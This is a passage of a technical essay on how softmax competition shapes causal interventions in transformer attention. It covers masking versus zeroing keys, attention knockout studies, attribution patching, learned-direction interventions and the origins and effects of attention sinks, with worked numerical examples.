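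Another of Cartwright's examples is a device sealed in a vacuum, with a cover that nobody can penetrate to affect one cause inside without affecting all the others. If causation required modularity, Cartwright argues, either such a device would be impossible or the steps inside it wouldn't be causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry that defends interventionism, answers that nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention, as long as there is a fact about what would happen if someone did. For instance, the moon's gravity causes the tides even if there is no physical way to alter its pull without disturbing the tides by some other route, because Newton's theory specifies what would happen if only the pull changed. This reply is hardly needed for transformers, since researchers can make the change and run the model.

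After Hausman and Woodward restated their argument, Cartwright (2006) continued the wider dispute in *From metaphysics to method*, calling their proof invalid. The proof concerned the causal Markov condition, which is about statistical independence. That condition matters less here because, as Asiaee notes, everything inside the network is deterministic for a given input and intervention.

Cartwright's doubts apply more strongly to simplified descriptions of a network than to its exact equations. Geiger and colleagues observe that, in a sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they have its weights and equations. They lack a simpler account that people can understand. Such an account of the three-key head might contain two separate rules, one giving 60 percent of the attention to the sink and the other giving 30 percent to A. Both rules are accurate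 for the original scores. But raising B's exponential from 1 to 5 lowers the sink's weight to 43 percent and A's to 21, although neither rule includes B.

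## Deleting or changing one key: what different interventions measure

To find out what token A does in the three-key head, a researcher can set its attention weight to zero or hide its key from the head. These interventions give different results because softmax redistributes A's attention only when its key is hidden.

### Zeroing and masking

As before, the output splits into key $j$'s part and its competitors' part, where $c_j$ is the competitor mean:

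$$o = a_j v_j + (1-a_j)\,c_j$$

Zeroing removes only the first term. Masking also rescales the second, so the output becomes $c_j$. Subtracting the original output gives the change in each case:

$$\Delta o_{\text{zero}} = -a_j v_j, \qquad \Delta o_{\text{mask}} = c_j - o = a_j(c_j - v_j)$$

The two changes differ by $a_j c_j$. For a key with any weight at all, they agree only when the competitor mean is zero.

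| Intervention | Sink's weight | A's weight | B's weight | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| Zero A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Mask A | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.29 | −0.39 |
| Zero B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Mask B | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | +0.23 |

Masking A lowers the output further than zeroing does because B, whose value is −2, picks up some of A's attention.

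The two methods can even change the output in opposite directions. Suppose a key has weight 0.3 and value 1, and the weighted mean of the other keys' values is 2, so the output is 1.7. Zeroing the key's value lowers the output to 1.4, but masking the key raises it to 2. This happens because the key adds 0.3 to the sum but also takes attention weight from keys whose values are larger on average.

The choice between masking and zeroing matters even when the attention weight is small. If the competitor mean stays the same, both changes are proportional to $a_j$, so their ratio doesn't depend on the weight. For token A, masking therefore has about 1.29 times the effect of zeroing, whatever A's weight.

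Zeroing and masking each give the same output as keeping A's weight and replacing its value. The replacement is zero for zeroing and the competitor mean for masking, which is what the head would have read in A's place. So the two interventions compare the token with different baselines.

Zeroing therefore measures what a token contributes at the current attention weights. These contributions sum to the output, since 0 from the sink, 0.3 from A and −0.2 from B make 0.1. Masking measures how the output would change if the head could not read the token, and these effects are not additive. Masking A alone changes the output by −0.39 and masking B alone changes it by +0.23, which sum to about −0.15, but masking both changes it by −0.10.

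Masking a key in one head differs from deleting the token from the text, because other heads can still read the token and later tokens may already have copied its information in earlier layers.

### Attention knockout in practice

Researchers often block chosen connections between tokens, in recent work usually by masking, and see how the model's behaviour changes. This is called attention knockout. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, used it to study how models connect a cultural item with an identity. In one example, the model is asked whether a festival should choose a Chinese presenter, a Caucasian American one, or either for a talk on Feng Shui. They measured how much more a model leans towards naming a person when the related identity is among the options.

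Two or three heads in each model seemed to be involved in the effect. Masking the connections in these heads through which the related identity's tokens read the item's tokens weakened the effect by 9 to 23 percent in eight models. Masking the unrelated identity's connections to the item strengthened it by 5 to 6 percent in the four instruction-tuned models. In each of those four models, 100 trials of masking randomly chosen heads from the same layers never matched the original result.

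These controls make it unlikely that masking an arbitrary identity or head would have had the same effect. They don't show whether the effect weakened because the related identity's tokens no longer received information from the item or because their attention shifted elsewhere. Random heads may also have given the item little attention before masking, so masking would hardly change their output either way.

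Floro and Benedetto also strengthened the connections, by moving each head's output further away from its masked output. With $o_{\text{mask}}$ for the masked output and $\alpha$ for the strength, the new output is

$$o_{\text{mask}} + \alpha\,(o - o_{\text{mask}}) = \alpha a_j v_j + (1-\alpha a_j)\,c_j$$

The right-hand side shows that this has the same effect as multiplying the key's weight by $\alpha$ and shrinking the competitors' weights to make room. (If the item has several tokens, $a_j$ is their total weight.) For token A, $\alpha = 2$ gives a weight of 0.6. If $\alpha$ is above about 3.3, A's weight would exceed 1 and the competitors' weights would be negative, which no scores could produce. The experiments used values of $\alpha$ up to 3 to measure the effect and up to 5 to generate text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect dropped substantially at $\alpha = 3$ instead of growing. Whether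 this value pushed the item's weight above 1 in the model's heads depends on how much attention they originally gave the item.

Knockout can also compare routes through a network. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, asked Qwen2.5-VL, which takes both images and text, questions about one image while showing it five irrelevant ones. They collected 2,323 questions that the model got right only without the extra images and 4,118 that it got right either way. Then they masked different connections in layers 9 to 17:

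| Connections masked | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Extra images to all other tokens | 56% | 5% |
| Extra images to text tokens | 47% | 5% |
| Extra images to the token that produces the answer | 3% | 2% |
| All earlier tokens to each image | 10% | 57% |

This is good evidence that much of the harm passes through the text tokens, but it leaves the same ambiguity. When text tokens can't attend to the extra images, they attend more to everything else, including the relevant image. The question's tokens gave images about 10 to 15 percent of their attention, and 23 to 39 percent of that went to the relevant image. If we take 12 and 30 percent as typical, the extra images held about 8 percent of the attention, and masking them raises every other weight by about 9 percent. The direct loss of 8 percent is similarly small, and we can't tell from the averages which effect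 matters more.

Huynh and colleagues also checked whether the longer input alone could explain the errors by replacing the extra images with black ones of the same size. Accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points instead of 13.3. Black images still add keys that compete for attention, but these may get lower scores than the keys of real photographs. The test rules out length as the main cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of what the extra images contain from the effect of how much attention they receive.

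In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) masked whole categories of input in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. One model's average success rate fell by 95.9 percentage points when the tokens that encode movements could not attend to the images. The other's fell by 70.5 points when its movement tokens could not attend to the prompt. In control tests, masking the instruction lowered the first model's rate by 1.3 points, and masking a newline token lowered the second's by 0.4. These small drops show that masking isn't destructive in itself, but a newline is a single token, and masking it may free far less attention than masking a whole prompt. Shi and colleagues sensibly describe the important routes as necessary "under this defined intervention".

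The controls in these three studies mainly vary which connections or inputs the researchers alter. One could separate the loss of a token's value from redistribution by zeroing the same connections and comparing the results, which differ within a single head by exactly $a_j c_j$.

### Moving attention between image tokens

An experimenter can choose where a key's attention goes instead of deleting the key. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, did this in models that answer questions about small details in large photographs. In many such models, a few image tokens receive over 100 times the attention they would get if the attention on the image were spread evenly, although they lie outside the object the question is about. Researchers have often assumed that this attention is misplaced and would be more useful elsewhere in the image.

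To test this, Zhang and colleagues redistributed the attention on these visual sinks to the other image tokens, in proportion to the attention each already had. Attention to the relevant object rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B, and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed flat in both. One possible reason is that the object still received little attention after the increase, since it covered only 0.3 to 0.4 percent of the image tokens. Another is that other heads had already supplied the necessary information.

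They also edited the sinks' keys, which lowers the sinks' scores and lets softmax redistribute the attention they lose. In the four models where this worked cleanly, most of that attention went to a sink in the text, usually the first token, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. We would expect this from proportional redistribution, because the text sink already held 40 to 57 percent. The object gained nothing noticeable. Heads that attended mostly to visual sinks had given it about a tenth of an even share, so a proportional increase added very little.

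The key edit changed accuracy by at most three percentage points and disturbed the models' predictions less than forcing attention onto the image did. The sinks' values help explain why. In these four models, visual sinks took 29 to 77 percent of the attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the size of the attention output. Removing their contribution without redistributing their attention barely changed the output's direction. The visual sinks' values also pointed in roughly the same direction as the text sink's, so moving attention from one to the other made little difference.

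Gemma 4 was an exception. Its visual sinks had values of ordinary size, and removing their contribution drastically changed the output's direction. How much a large attention weight matters therefore depends on the value attached to it and on what would replace it.

### Saturated weights

Testing every key by changing it and rerunning the model is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the output responds to tiny changes. This can fail badly when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. The sigmoid curve that links a weight to its key's score has slope $a_j(1-a_j)$, so it is almost flat at both ends. Researchers call a weight in one of these flat regions saturated. A large enough change in the score can still carry it across the steep middle of the curve:

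| Weight before | Slope | Change in score | Weight predicted from slope | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | +7 | 0.008 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 (token A) | 0.21 | +0.69 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −7 | 0.992 | 0.48 |

The prediction is good for token A but useless for the other two. Changes this large can happen in real models. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, the tokens' combined share of the attention on the image rose from almost nothing to 91–97 percent. With random keys of the same size, their share was at most 9 percent.

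Kramár and colleagues identified this problem in 2024 in attribution patching (AtP), a fast method they set out to improve. Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each internal value, so testing every neuron on a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla would take 2.7 billion runs. AtP estimates all the effects for a pair of prompts from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. It multiplies the change in each internal value between the two prompts by the gradient on the original prompt. If a key's attention weight is saturated on the original prompt, the gradient is tiny, and AtP can miss the key even if it matters.

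Their improved method, AtP*, handles softmax exactly and uses gradients only for what comes after it. For each key or query, it computes the attention weights that would result from the replacement. It then multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient of the measured quantity $L$ with respect to that weight, and adds up the products:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \sum_k (a_k' - a_k)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k}$$

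Here $a_k'$ is the new weight on key $k$. Replacing a key also requires summing over all the queries that attend to it. The extra computation for all keys and queries together is less than that of two forward passes.

If the measured quantity is just the output of the three-key head, the gradients are the values 0, 1 and −2, and the estimate is exact. Masking A changes the weights by +0.26, −0.30 and +0.04, so the estimate is −0.39, as before. AtP without the correction couldn't estimate this effect, because masking changes A's score by minus infinity.

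Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on the language model Pythia-12B, using a pair of prompts about the countries of Barcelona and Beijing. They ranked attention components by AtP's estimates and by the true effects of patching. AtP ranked many important keys and queries far too low, including many where patching substantially changed an attention weight. Recomputing softmax accounted for most of the improvement, while a second correction, for effects that nearly cancel, contributed less. The estimate can still be inaccurate in later layers, where the method still relies on gradients.

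### Learned directions that work through attention

Saturation also affects experiments in which researchers train an intervention to have a particular effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction in the vector at one position, then patches only the part of the vector that lies along it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that patching one learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole vector. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole vector. Researchers nonetheless often take a large effect as evidence that they have found where the model represents a concept.

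How can a part have a larger effect than the whole? Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the vectors from the two inputs, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the vector. To a first approximation, copying everything changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$, while patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by

$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The effects along a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole effect, so one of them can exceed the whole only if the others sum to a negative number. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so copying everything has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of about 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of about −0.21. Patching only the halfway direction shifts the vector's second coordinate, which the change of input does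 not affect.

A larger effect may only mean that training rewarded larger effects, so it doesn't show that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly. To test this, researchers trained DAS on the last vector before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. With the usual training objective, the learned effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times the effect of changing the whole input, depending on the model. When they changed the objective to target the whole-input effect, the learned effect was typically within 3 percent of it.

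Tanyel and Ayvaz compared intervening on learned directions with copying the whole state at 18,221 combinations of layer, text region and task inside six small models. The learned directions had significantly larger effects at 16,489 of them. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the measurements with all later attention weights frozen, the summed effect of copying the whole state fell by 10 percent, while that of the learned directions fell by 39 percent. The gap between the two summed effects shrank by 58 percent.

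The contrast is starkest in one example, where Qwen2.5-0.5B judges the sentiment of a movie review. Copying the whole vector at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9 percent of the effect of changing the entire review. Intervening along the learned direction produced 86 percent, but only 9 percent with attention frozen. Most of its effect therefore came through attention weights, including the last word's attention to "cherished".

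They also worked out how a direction can do this. Let $g$ be the gradient of a head's score for some position with respect to the vector there. Copying the whole state changes the score by $g \cdot \Delta$, while the best single direction changes it by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(g \cdot \Delta + \|g\|\,\|\Delta\|\right)$$

where $\|g\|$ and $\|\Delta\|$ are the lengths of the two vectors. If $g$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, copying everything leaves the score unchanged, but a single direction can still raise it by half the product of the lengths.

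Raising a position's attention score by $\log(1/a)$, where $a$ is its original weight, gives it at least half of the head's attention. A rise of about 2.3 is enough for a weight of 0.1, about 6.9 for a weight of 0.001, and about 13.8 for a weight of one in a million. Because the required rise grows so slowly as the weight shrinks, even a tiny weight offers limited protection against an intervention trained to raise it.

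This calculation assumes that the competitors' scores stay fixed and that the change in the vector is fairly small. It also covers only the first layer that reads the altered vector. In the movie review, attention to "cherished" hardly rose in that layer but increased in later ones. Across the experiments, a prediction based on the formula identified where learned effects ran through attention no better than simpler measures did, such as the size of the change in the vector. The formula shows that a learned direction can capture attention in this way, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

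Based on the 90 percent figure, redistribution seems to play a modest part when researchers copy whole states in these models, which have at most about a billion parameters. But the figure is a net effect, so changes in attention that raise the output at some locations can cancel changes that lower it at others. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting any learned effect next to the whole-state effect at the same location, and repeating the measurement with attention frozen.

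## Attention sinks as competitors

In the three-key head, the sink's exponential is larger than those of A and B combined, so the sink affects their weights more than they affect each other. Many heads in real language models also have a dominant sink, usually the first token of the text.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30 percent of its attention on average. The texts were 64 tokens long, so an even spread of attention would give the first token about 7 percent. By this measure, 99 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B had sinks, as did 97 percent in Mistral 7B and 77 percent in GPT-2 XL. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 80 percent and still finds sinks in 46 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 percent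 in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, 46 percent of its heads had sinks after 100 billion tokens of training, and 63 percent after 200 billion.

A sink forms on the first token almost regardless of which token it is. Gu and colleagues fed Llama 3 8B random tokens instead of natural text, and 91 percent of its heads still had sinks. Repeating a single token throughout the text brought the figure to zero, because in Llama every position then has the same vector and the first token loses its advantage over its competitors. GPT-2 XL adds a different learned vector at each position, and 62 percent of its heads still had sinks when the tokens were all the same.

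### Attention that has to go somewhere

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" and gave the most common explanation of why sinks form. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a head must put its attention somewhere even if no earlier token matches the query. The least harmful place is a token that adds little to the output. The first token is a natural candidate because every later token can attend to it.

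Suppose the three-key head should output roughly zero for some query. Without the sink, A would need exactly two-thirds of the attention and B one-third, and a change in either value would upset this balance. With the sink, the head only needs to give the sink a higher score. Raising the sink's exponential from 6 to 96 cuts the output from 0.1 to 0.01, a tenfold reduction that doesn't depend on the values of A and B.

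Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that marks the start of the text. They compare this behavior to an if-else statement. Of the value vectors they plotted, the start token's is the smallest and the apostrophe's is the largest, so the head adds a large vector to the residual stream after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

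Gu and colleagues tested more directly whether harmlessness makes a good sink in general, not just in one well-chosen head. In models with about 60 million parameters, they gave every head an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the head's output. In the ordinary model, 18 percent of heads had a sink on the first token. With the extra key, that sink disappeared and 73 percent of heads had one on the new key. The model predicted text as well as the ordinary one.

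The experimenters then gave the extra key a fixed nonzero value. As they increased its size, attention moved back to the first token. At the largest size in one series, only 1.5 percent of heads had a sink on the extra key, while 26 percent had one on the first token. This is good evidence for the explanation because the experimenters changed only the extra key's value, and the trained heads then put less attention on that key.

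### A task that requires a sink

These results leave open whether a model could do the same work without a sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a softmax transformer needs a sink to perform one simple task.

Each input in this task is a sequence of vectors. The first is a start token with no content. One later token, at a random position, is the trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens. Three coordinates of each vector mark the token's type, and the others hold random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero. If the contents after the start token are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the 6 belongs to the trigger, the correct outputs for the content are 0, 0, 4 and 0.

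Ran-Milo's first theorem covers models with one layer and one softmax head. Error here is the largest mistake at any position of any possible input. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level below which every such model gives the start token an attention weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at all positions except the trigger, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs.

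The proof starts from the opposite assumption, that ordinary tokens keep a noticeable share of the attention at some non-trigger position however small the error becomes. The output there must be close to zero whatever the tokens contain, so their values must be close to zero too. The values can't cancel one another instead, because each token must also produce an output of zero in a shorter sequence, where no other value can cancel its own and its weight is at least as large.

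At the trigger, however, the head must output the contents of the same tokens using the same values. Suppose two ordinary tokens have near-zero values and contents that differ in one coordinate, and each is placed between the start token and an identical trigger. The two correct averages differ by half the difference between the tokens. But the head's two outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's own value they include, so they can differ only along a single line. Because the theorem assumes at least two content coordinates, the tokens can be chosen so that their contents differ in a direction off this line. The head must then get at least one of the two averages wrong.

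The values of ordinary tokens must be large enough to be useful at the trigger, so at every other position attention has to go to the start token, the only alternative. When the start token is alone in the sequence, its value determines the whole output, which must be zero.

A second theorem covers models with several layers of one head each, but its conclusion is weaker. For nearly all inputs whose trigger comes third or later, at least one layer must give the start token almost all the attention at some non-trigger position. The theorem doesn't specify which layer or which position.

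A third theorem shows that the need for a sink comes from softmax rather than the task. In ReLU attention, each weight is the score if the score is positive and zero otherwise. Ran-Milo divides each weight by the number of tokens so far, not counting the start token. This division creates no competition, since the number of tokens doesn't depend on their scores. When the query comes from the trigger, the head can give a score of 1 to every key except the start token's. For all other queries, it can give every key a score of 0. It then solves the task perfectly with no attention on the start token.

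Ran-Milo trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens. A single softmax head put nearly all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position, while a ReLU head did the task about as well with almost no attention on the start token.

Ran-Milo points out that the argument works for any attention mechanism in which the weights always sum to at least some positive amount and adding a key never increases the weight of an existing one. Both properties are basic features of competition for a fixed total, and neither requires the exponential in softmax.

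The theorems leave out several parts of a real transformer, including feed-forward blocks, residual connections and multiple heads per layer. The restriction to one head matters because two heads can solve the task without sinks at the non-trigger positions. One head could always output the average of the tokens after the start token, and the other could cancel it by outputting the same average with the opposite sign. At the trigger, the second head would instead attend to the start token and add nothing, leaving the correct average. This solution uses the start token only at the trigger, the reverse of the pattern in the first theorem.

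In Ran-Milo's experiments, training didn't lead to this solution. In a model with two layers of two heads each, every head had a strong sink at the non-trigger positions. In a model with four layers of four heads each, one head gave the start token almost no attention while others had clear sinks. The theorems explain why a softmax model that does this sort of task might have sinks, but not why most of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B have them. Whether the same explanation applies to Llama depends on how many of its heads work like the apostrophe head in Gemma.

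### Attention without a fixed total

If the fixed total causes sinks, they should disappear from a language model when it is gone. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with the sigmoid function. Each key's weight then depends only on its own score and lies between 0 and 1, with no constraint on the sum. They also trained a version that divides the sigmoids by their total, which restores the competition:

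| Attention in a 60-million-parameter model | Heads with sinks | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the total | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not divided | 0.4% | 3.70 |

Sinks returned with the division, so the shape of the sigmoid function can't be what removes them. In models with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with undivided sigmoids reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45 percent to 2.5 percent and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

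Allowing negative weights also seems to remove the need for a sink. In one variant, Gu and colleagues applied a form of normalization to scores that could be positive or negative, and only 0.2 percent of heads had sinks. This fits Ran-Milo's argument, since negative weights let a head cancel one token's contribution with another's. However, the variant predicted text less well, with a loss of 3.85.

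### Over-mixing and training length

Attention averages information from different tokens, so a deep stack of attention layers can make the tokens' vectors too similar to be useful. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing, and argue that sinks have the further benefit of limiting it by keeping many heads nearly inactive.

An upper limit on how much a small change in one token's initial vector can alter another token's final vector supports this. Information can travel between the two tokens along many paths, moving from token to token through the layers. The attention weights along each path are multiplied together, and the limit is proportional to the sum of these products. A sink takes weight away from the other tokens and so lowers the limit. However, the derivation holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out redistribution. A change to one token can also change its key, and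 thus every weight in the same softmax.

Barbero and colleagues changed the word "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare that they gave to Gemma 7B. The change spread much further through the model when they removed the start token, which also removed the sink. But removing a model's usual first token can also impair it more generally. When they trained small models with a start token always in first position, deleting that token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the spread in Gemma may therefore reflect this general impairment rather than the mixing that sinks normally prevent.

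The over-mixing account predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama 3.1 figures fit the first prediction, but Gu and colleagues compared five model families at a lower threshold and found that larger models had more obvious sinks only in the Pythia family. Barbero and colleagues tested the second prediction by training models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

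Sun and colleagues got results that are hard to square with this. They varied which positions in a text counted towards the training loss, and measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among:

| Positions that counted in training | Heads with sinks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
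| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

Extending the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens made little difference. This may be consistent with Barbero and colleagues' finding that the growth of sinks levels off, since a larger model might reach that level on shorter texts. But sinks were much rarer when only later positions were counted, where each token has over a thousand others to mix with. If sinks developed mainly to prevent over-mixing in long texts, we would expect them to be more common there.

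Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts. In their view, a head that tracks nearby words can use the sink to reduce the influence of distant ones.

Another possibility is that some of the sinks moved. Their baseline model was trained to predict every token after the first, but the models in the later-position runs never had to predict the first thousand or more tokens. That might make other early tokens suitable as sinks. When Gu and colleagues trained models to predict only what followed a five-token prefix, the sink could appear on any token in the prefix instead of always on the first. Sun and colleagues use the same measure of sinks, which is calculated for one position at a time, usually the first, so it could miss attention that had moved to other tokens. Measuring the attention on all the early positions in their models would show whether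 this happened.

The share of heads with sinks also depends on the architecture. Sun and colleagues found sinks in 4 percent of heads when queries and keys had 8 dimensions and in 46 percent when they had 128. They suggest that larger vectors leave more room to separate the sink's key from the others. They also multiplied each head's output by a learned factor, or gate, which the model computes from the current token's vector. This reduced the share of heads with sinks to 6 percent without changing the perplexity. With a fixed gate, the share was 41 percent.

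Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts, while Sun and colleagues conclude that models can do without them and perform just as well. The gating results favour Sun and colleagues, at least as measured by perplexity. They are also consistent with Ran-Milo's theorems, which show that a model can't do the trigger task without sinks if it relies on softmax alone, but don't rule out a sink-free model with a gate that can turn a head off. The models trained only on later positions had no gates, but they don't contradict the theorems either, because 5.8 percent of the roughly one thousand heads in such a model is still around 60 heads with sinks.

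Models also differ in how they give the first token its high score. In GPT-2, queries include a learned constant vector, or bias. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that the first position's key lines up with this bias, which adds about the same large amount to the first token's score for every query. In the layers studied, the first token received 56 percent of the attention on average. Removing the bias reduced this to 25 percent, and replacing the first position's vector with the second's reduced it to 2 percent. Removing the token's own embedding had no effect.

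Many other models with sinks have no query bias, and some have no position vectors of this sort. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that different architectures produce sinks in different ways, so a method for removing them from one model may not work in another. These sinks all have the same effect on the other keys in the softmax.

### The sink as a gate

That effect has a simple form when the sink's value is zero. Let $a_s$, $s_s$ and $v_s$ be the sink's weight, score and value, and let $c_s$ be its competitor mean, which is what the head would output if softmax covered only the other tokens. The head's output splits as before into the sink's part and the rest, and the first part vanishes when $v_s = 0$:

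$$o = a_s v_s + (1-a_s)\,c_s = (1-a_s)\,c_s$$

The output is thus ordinary attention over the other tokens multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, call this number an implicit gate. Since $a_s$ is a sigmoid of the sink's score minus $L_s$, the logarithm of its competitors' summed exponentials, the gate is the same sigmoid with the sign reversed:

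$$1-a_s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(L_s-s_s)}}$$

In the three-key head, attention over A and B alone would give $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-2) = 0.25$. The gate is 0.4, so the output is 0.1. If A and B matched the query better, $L_s$ and the gate would both increase. The gate is 0.5 when $L_s$ equals the sink's score. If a head has several sinks, the gate is one minus their total weight.

Sun and colleagues' gates made sinks unnecessary because a gate, like a sink, can turn a head down when the head has nothing useful to add. Several newer models have a version of one or the other built in.

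But an implicit gate isn't a separate part of the head. Changing only the sink's score changes the gate and leaves $c_s$ alone, while changing any other key's score usually affects both. Doubling A's exponential from 3 to 6 raises the gate from 0.40 to 0.54. It also raises $c_s$ from 0.25 to 0.57, because A now has a larger share of the attention that doesn't go to the sink. The output triples, from 0.10 to 0.31. Someone who ignored the gate and attributed this increase to A's better match with the query would overestimate how far attention had shifted from B to A.

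### How a dominant sink affects the other weights

As the sink's weight grows, the other keys compete less with one another and more with the sink. In the following table, A and B start with exponentials of 3 and 1, and the sink's exponential varies. The last three columns give the percentage changes in weights when one exponential doubles.

| Sink's exponential | Sink's weight | A's weight when A doubles | B's weight when A doubles | A's and B's weights when the sink doubles |
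|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sink | 0 | +14% | −43% | |
| 6 | 0.60 | +54% | −23% | −38% |
| 96 | 0.96 | +94% | −3% | −49% |
| 396 | 0.99 | +99% | −1% | −50% |

With no sink, doubling A's exponential takes away nearly half of B's attention. With a sink that holds 99 percent, B hardly changes, because almost all of A's extra attention comes from the sink. The ratio $a_j/a_s$ is still $e^{s_j-s_s}$, so when the sink's weight is close to 1,

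$$a_j \approx e^{s_j-s_s}$$

Each key's weight then depends on its own score and the sink's, but barely on the other keys' scores. This is close to attention without a fixed total, where each key's weight doesn't depend on the other keys.

This makes the ordinary tokens look nearly modular. Raising A's score moderately changes A's weight but barely changes B's, so an experimenter can reasonably measure A's effect without listing all the other tokens. However, the dependence has moved to the sink, whose score now affects every ordinary token's weight at almost the full rate.

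The sink's score depends on the query, so A's and B's weights may rise and fall together from one query to the next. Someone who observes only the weights might think that one drives the other, or that both tokens are becoming more relevant, when only the sink's score has changed. They could detect this from the log-ratio of A's weight to B's, which the sink's score doesn't affect.

The near-independence also breaks down when a token matches the query strongly. Suppose the sink's exponential is 396 and A's rises from 3 to 3,000, an increase of about 6.9 in its score. A's weight rises from less than 1 percent to 88 percent, and B's already small weight falls by 88 percent. The apostrophe head switches this way whenever an apostrophe appears. So the other weights are nearly independent when the sink dominates and the head adds least to the residual stream, but much less so when the head becomes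 active.

### Removing a sink

The sink in the three-key head contributes nothing to the sum, so zeroing its weight or its value leaves the output at 0.1. Masking its key raises the output by a factor of 2.5, to 0.25. In general, masking a sink with zero value multiplies the output by $1/(1-a_s)$. This factor is 5 for a sink with 80 percent of the attention and 100 for one with 99 percent.

Without the sink, the other tokens also have much larger effects:

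| Three-key head | Output | Change from masking A | Change from zeroing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sink | 0.10 | −0.39 | −0.30 |
| Without the sink | 0.25 | −2.25 | −0.75 |

When the sink is present, masking A sends most of its attention to the sink, which adds nothing to the output because its value is zero. Without the sink, all of A's attention goes to B and the output falls to −2. Masking A then has three times the effect of zeroing it, compared with 1.29 times when the sink is present. The effects of the two interventions differ by A's weight times its competitor mean, and the sink keeps that mean close to zero. A strong sink therefore makes the choice between masking and zeroing matter less for every other token in the head, but the choice matters a great deal for the sink itself.

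Xiao and colleagues ran into the effect of masking sinks in 2023, while looking for a way to run models on very long texts. A language model normally stores the keys and values of every earlier token, which takes more and more memory. An obvious way to save space is to keep only the most recent ones. This has the same effect on later queries as masking all the older tokens, and it worked well until the first tokens dropped out of the store. Keeping the first four tokens as well repaired most of the damage:

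| Model | Perplexity with recent tokens only | Perplexity with the first four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 5,158 | 5.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.6 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.9 | 12.12 |

The texts and the amount of storage differ between some models, so the comparison is within each row. Each pair of runs stored the same number of tokens, so keeping the first four meant dropping four others. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks in Llama-2-13B, the perplexity was still only 5.60. The model evidently needed some tokens in those positions, but it hardly mattered which ones. Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that removing the first tokens removes a large part of the softmax denominator, which changes all the remaining weights.

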